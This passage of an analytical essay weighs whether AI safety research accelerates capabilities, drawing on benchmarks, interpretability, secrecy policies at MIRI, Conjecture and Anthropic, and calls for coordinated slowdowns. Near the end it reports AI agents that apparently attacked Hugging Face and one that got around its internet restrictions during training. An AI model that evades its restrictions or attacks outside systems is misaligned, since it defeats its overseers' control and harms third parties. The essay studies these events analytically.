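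Marks says that some of his team's work at Anthropic makes models more commercially valuable. He also thinks much of the safety work people will want from AI, such as investigating an incident and writing a broadly accurate report, has no simple score. If he is right, researchers cannot avoid the overlap between safety and capabilities work by choosing only tasks with clear answers. None of these studies measured how much sooner advanced AI might arrive because of better oversight.

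### Tests that become targets

Outsiders can use tests of what AI can do to judge how worried to be, but developers can also use them to find where their models fall short. In November 2024, Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished maths problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed at about the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

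In January 2025, critics complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

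No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from a good test without training on it, for instance by using the scores to choose between two versions of a model. So some contributors who wanted to help the public follow AI progress had also helped a leading developer measure its own progress.

Companies more openly treated SWE-bench Verified as a target. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, partly to help track whether its models could act autonomously in risky ways. It consists of 500 programming tasks that software developers had checked for fairness. Companies soon advertised new models by their scores on it.

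In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) then built 2,438 training tasks of the same general kind and used them to raise success rates on SWE-bench tests by up to 19 percentage points. The format came from an earlier academic benchmark, so OpenAI's safety work deserves only part of the credit or blame. Companies also need tests of coding ability for their own reasons and would have made others. There is a stronger case for testing how well AI can design dangerous biological agents, since few customers want that ability and governments need to know about it.

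### Looking inside models

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works by studying its internal activity. It could speed up AI by showing engineers why one design works better than another. Researchers at Anthropic found parts of language models that continue patterns from earlier in a text, which they called induction heads. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry".

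In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a task based on this finding to see what alternatives to the transformer failed to do, then designed a component that could do it. A small model combining this component with a little of the transformer's attention mechanism slightly outperformed a transformer of the same size. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) designed a faster alternative to the transformer and tested it on an induction-head task. Interpretability helped these researchers choose what to test, but they still had to invent the designs, and transformers remained dominant.

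More recent work uses interpretability during training. A concept inside a model often corresponds to a direction $v$ in its internal activity $h$. If $v$ has length one, subtracting the part of $h$ that points along it removes the concept:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues did this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) while training models on data that tends to make them misbehave beyond the training task. The method cut misaligned answers tenfold without reducing performance on that task. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents used a related technique, editing the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

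*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a reward based on internal signs that it was inventing facts. Combined with a system that monitored the model's answers, this training cut invented facts by more than half. Law firms and hospitals would pay for that improvement, and the same approach might supply rewards for other tasks that lack an answer key. But while the experiments made models more reliable, none showed a gain in general capability at the frontier.

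### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability

Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and combined them into one number for each model:

$$C_m = \sum_b w_b\, z_{mb}.$$

Here $z_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, adjusted so that all benchmarks use the same scale. The weights $w_b$ come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. That combination accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed.

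Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. The correlation was about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and much weaker for tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more.

These results cover models available by 2024, so the correlations may be different now. They also don't show that working on a correlated benchmark speeds up AI. For example, a researcher might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training it to admit ignorance, which adds little to its capability. The results better support the worry that companies can present ordinary progress as safety progress, and that safety researchers can spend their time on problems that larger models would have solved anyway.

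A study by Chen and colleagues shows how easily a safety test can miss a gain in capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. But a method that raised the safety scores by making the model smarter would have passed. They would have caught it if they had limited gains as well as losses.

### People and money

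In April 2025, three months after the FrontierMath dispute, Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do human jobs. Epoch AI had received much of its funding from donors worried about AI risk, and its staff had spent years learning what drives AI progress. Jaan Tallinn, a leading funder of AI safety research, has also funded AI development. He led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million.

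That much money could help a new company a great deal but would make almost no difference to a frontier developer now. A new engineer also matters less now that companies employ thousands of them and AI does more of the coding. But if Africa is right that judgement is becoming scarcer than technical labour, companies gain more than before from hiring a senior safety researcher who is good at choosing research directions.

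Even people who want to warn the public have a reason to join these companies first. A commenter on Ngo's post cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became widely known for his warnings about AI. The commenter argued that he would have had trouble getting noticed if he had been more cautious and never joined. Many such people work on safety or policy there, so they may do little to advance capabilities.

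### Where the evidence is strongest

The strongest evidence that safety work could speed up AI comes from people changing jobs. Irving's arrival at DeepMind showed that one well-informed person could change a company's direction, and Mechanize is an example of people still moving from safety-funded work to building AI. The evidence is next strongest for benchmarks, because researchers have trained models on tasks built to resemble them. Scalable oversight comes third. Better judging has improved models, and Marks confirms that some of this work has commercial value.

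Interpretability research has helped engineers test new designs, but there is little sign that it has had a large effect on frontier models. There is good evidence that AI agents can improve a measurable score, but nobody has shown that using them for alignment research has sped up frontier AI. The evidence is weakest for safety benchmarks that track general ability, because a correlation does not show that using them speeds up AI progress. Of the three, automated alignment research could do the most harm.

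Some safety work carries much less risk of this kind. Proofs about when debate between AI systems favours honest answers give companies little they can use to train models. Methods for estimating how often a model will do something rare and dangerous can reveal a problem without making the model more capable. The risk is less clear for systems that catch an AI agent sabotaging its work, because they may allow companies to use risky models sooner. Better protection against the theft of model parameters carries hardly any risk and slows the spread of capabilities to other developers.

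## What researchers do to avoid speeding up AI, and what it costs

Researchers who fear that a project will speed up AI can avoid the topic, keep the result private or publish it late. Several groups have tried these approaches, and enough time has passed to judge some of their attempts.

### MIRI's closed research

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit for safety. The main project it withheld, begun in 2017, was a search for new foundations for AI that would not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments developers use to train today's models.

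Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that nobody could tell in advance whether such work would help capabilities. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for each result, which show how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't make calculations faster. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop systems that can recognise a picture of a cat, although the theory can't do this by itself. In his view, MIRI should spread its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but doing so might cause harm if they were like probability theory, and it could take years to find out which they were.

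Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own research. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. He expected it to make hiring, getting outside feedback, fundraising and administration substantially harder.

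Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least generate data about the consequences. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

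Secrecy may not have caused the failure, though outside critics might have found the problems sooner. MIRI revealed too little for outsiders to tell whether anyone else has had the same ideas. Few people were likely to look for those ideas, since most of the field was using gradient descent. If the work led nowhere, keeping it private probably did little to slow AI.

Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default in 2020. The employee recalled that MIRI had adopted this stance "years ago" but did not say whether it still applied. The original reason for it has weakened since 2018. Soares noted that if AGI was close, a new basic theory would have little time to influence capabilities. This makes hiding basic theory less important, but it does not justify publishing a training method that developers could use next month.

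### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture started work in March 2022 and published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that July. The policy uses "infohazard" mainly to mean information that could bring AGI sooner. Staff may share secret projects only with named people, private projects only with certain groups, and public projects with anyone. A new project starts as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. Staff may not even reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published method for training networks faster, because that would draw attention to the method. Anyone, including senior leaders, who deliberately leaks such information loses their job.

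Conjecture limits access inside the company because secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 30 people has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%.$$

At Conjecture, releasing a private project requires the agreement of everyone working on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Christiano and Yudkowsky as trusted outsiders. The rule protects against one person wrongly deciding that a result is harmless, but it also makes harmless results more likely to be withheld, because any member of the project can block a release.

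Conjecture recognised that secrecy could hinder useful research. It reckoned that 99 percent of ideas are "brain food" for other researchers rather than solutions, and are valuable only if people share them. It also tried to hide how many secret projects it had, so outsiders can't tell what it withheld or whether others have found the same things. The policy is still on its website, but the company may no longer follow it.

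### Holding back Claude

Anthropic had the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT six to nine months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it had put safety research ahead of a public release and that it generally did not publish capabilities research.

If Anthropic had released Claude first, the commercial race might have begun a few months earlier. This is the best example here of restraint that could have made a large difference, because the public had not yet seen a chatbot that good and Anthropic could choose when to release one. But the delay lasted only until a competitor released its own. Anthropic also gave up the advantage of being first, which OpenAI used to attract users and money.

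Anthropic's position on releases did not last. Several people who had spoken with its leaders believed it would build strong models for research but release only models behind the public frontier. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* objected that the first Claude already seemed ahead of anything public when it came out. Anthropic later released models it openly described as advancing the frontier. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complains that no employee publicly resigned over the change. He thinks employees and outsiders could have responded better when Amodei abandoned his intention not to advance capabilities if he had stated it publicly.

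Anthropic still keeps many methods private, as its redactions to METR's November assessment show. But it uses those methods to build its own models, whereas MIRI neither published its ideas nor built products with them. Keeping a method private may slow competitors, but it does not slow the company using it. The policy also depended on what counted as capabilities research. Anthropic published a paper on training its assistant with RLHF because it considered this safety work, though the method also made the assistant a better product.

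### Ideas left unwritten in Prague

In early 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague kept its ideas about language models to itself. Jan, a member of the group, says in the comments on *What just happened?* that these ideas went beyond giving models a scratchpad for their thoughts. The group had also seen the value of harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task. It believed it understood why models would be bad at long tasks and what could be done about it.

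Other people soon had similar ideas. AutoGPT, an open-source program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks in a loop, appeared at the end of March 2023, so the group's silence can't have delayed harnesses by much. It might have delayed reasoning models more, since OpenAI didn't release its first, o1-preview, until September 2024. But OpenAI must have begun its own work well before then, and chain-of-thought prompting was already public.

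It is also unclear how much a written account would have helped developers. One commenter thought that having the idea was a small part of what makes a capabilities advance difficult. Another replied that this is true only because most ideas are bad, and that someone with the right idea may save others a lot of work. ACS's restraint was a choice about particular ideas, not a published policy, and Jan does not say whether the group would make the same choice today.

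### Credit, money and staff

Jan mainly argued that people get almost no credit for steps they did not take. He thinks that if ACS had pursued its ideas about language models, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it struggled with staffing and funding until 2025. Another commenter found in public records that ACS had received about $2 million in all. Its funding has increased since 2026, but Jan says this does not change his argument. Restraint may explain only part of its difficulties, since theoretical research can be hard to fund anyway.

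By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year even though most of its research was private. More than two-thirds of the money came from one large donor, Open Philanthropy. A new group without such a donor would find it much harder to fund secret research. A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser argued that withholding work might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money but was a poor way to raise it from the public. The reader asked MIRI to at least reveal how many hours its secret projects had taken and what kind of projects they were. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the main reason for the lack of detail, and that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one to donors.

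Donors can't easily distinguish a secretive group that is hiding an important discovery from one that has found nothing. A commenter on Ngo's post suggested that researchers publish a hash of each idea they withhold. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it lets the author prove later that they had already written it. Once someone else published the idea, the researcher could reveal the original text and claim credit. Another commenter had considered doing this but decided it was too much work, because proving that you had a good version of an idea requires a detailed account and perhaps experiments.

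Funders could instead penalise work that speeds up AI. A participant in the discussion preferred this because harmful work leaves evidence, whereas anyone can claim to have held back harmful work. But to set the penalty, funders would still have to estimate how soon others would have done the same work.

Ngo accepts that restraint means giving up money and status. He expects groups that reward restraint to achieve more of their goals in the long run, even if they stay smaller because many people can't make that sacrifice. Jan doubts that most people can keep making it without slipping into the rationalisation Ngo describes, so he would rather change what the field rewards than rely on self-sacrifice.

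### Knowing less about AI

Christiano thought that giving up whole topics would do damage far out of proportion to their number. Avoidance can also leave individual researchers with a worse understanding of AI. Newcomers to machine learning often have ideas that they expect to improve models. When they try one, they usually find that it fails, is already known or is more complicated than they thought. Someone who doesn't try such ideas for fear of speeding up AI never learns this, and may overestimate how dangerous their own ideas are and how close AGI is, because the field seems full of easy improvements that nobody has made.

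The simplest remedy is to do the experiment and publish only if the result seems safe. This is easier at a private institute than at a university, where a doctoral student needs publications to get a job. Students can still learn a lot by reproducing published results or testing when they stop holding, and this work gives leading developers little new information.

Private experiments teach only the people who run them. Soares acknowledged in MIRI's update that the longer a group waits to release a result, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to duplicate the work. If a group spends six months on a dead end that another group had already found but kept private, secrecy has wasted six months of work without slowing capabilities.

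### Would it be good if every developer knew?

Sam Marks of Anthropic asks himself how he would feel if his research were published. If he thinks it would be good for all AI developers to know the result, he takes that as evidence that he wasn't working mainly to help Anthropic beat its competitors. Because the test is about who benefits, a result that speeds up every developer a little could still pass if the gain in safety outweighs the speedup.

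Suppose a team at an AI company builds a judge that catches 80 percent of the false claims in reports written by AI systems, up from 60 percent with its old judge. If every developer had the new judge, people could put more trust in an AI's account of an accident or a failed experiment. But developers could also use it to train models that write better reports for banks and consultants. If most leading developers already have judges as good, publishing this one would do little to speed up AI and would give smaller developers a useful safety tool. If no other developer is close, the commercial effect could be much larger.

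The team might publish the false claims that its old judge missed and keep the method for training the new one private. Outsiders could then check their own systems for the same weakness. But if the company trains its products with the new judge, it still speeds up progress on its own models while denying other developers the safety benefit. If the team is happy with this but would object to competitors having the judge, Marks's test suggests that the project is mainly about winning.

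Marks says he now publishes less of his work, and that this may be a bad sign. Some of the work is too dull to publish, because it applies an obvious technique to problems specific to Anthropic's training system. Some would reveal confidential information about that system. And some makes models more valuable commercially, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors. Ngo thinks these difficulties come from the strategy itself, and compares them to the ones an engineer would face trying to publish work on aiming weapons.

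### Slowing down together

MIRI eventually moved away from relying on its own research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority. It hoped governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

Even the largest AI company, if it pauses alone, can delay progress at the frontier only by the length of its lead. Companies that pause together avoid this limit. Suppose the leading developer pauses for two weeks and its closest competitor is one week behind. If the competitor carries on, progress at the frontier is delayed by only one week, and the leader loses first place. If both pause, progress is delayed by two weeks and neither loses its position.

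In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Calls for a general slowdown grew later that year, with the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to accepting evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Evaluators can tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but they do not slow it down.

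Other powerful people were less willing to support an industry-wide slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg suggested that companies could delay their own models instead. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

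Developers paused some of their own work, mostly after losing control of AI agents. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The hold ended on 28 August, and six days later the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

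In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits.

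These decisions show that a few executives can still slow frontier development, at least for a time. Christiano thinks his early work brought powerful AI closer by a few days, which is shorter than a two-week pause at a leading company. But such a pause delays advanced AI by less than two weeks if competitors continue or the company uses the idle chips for other research. The pauses are weak evidence that appeals work, since OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's essay and its second followed another escape. METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled mostly covers the months before the essay, so it can't settle whether appeals work either.

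Marks favours requiring every developer to use a substantial share of its computing power for safety research and to publish the results. Suppose the share were a fifth, all taken from training new models, and training computation would otherwise grow four- to fivefold a year. Developers would then reach each later level of training computation seven to eight weeks late. No company would fall behind its competitors by complying, and smaller safety groups would get results they couldn't afford to produce themselves. But the delay would be shorter if the published research also helped developers train better models.
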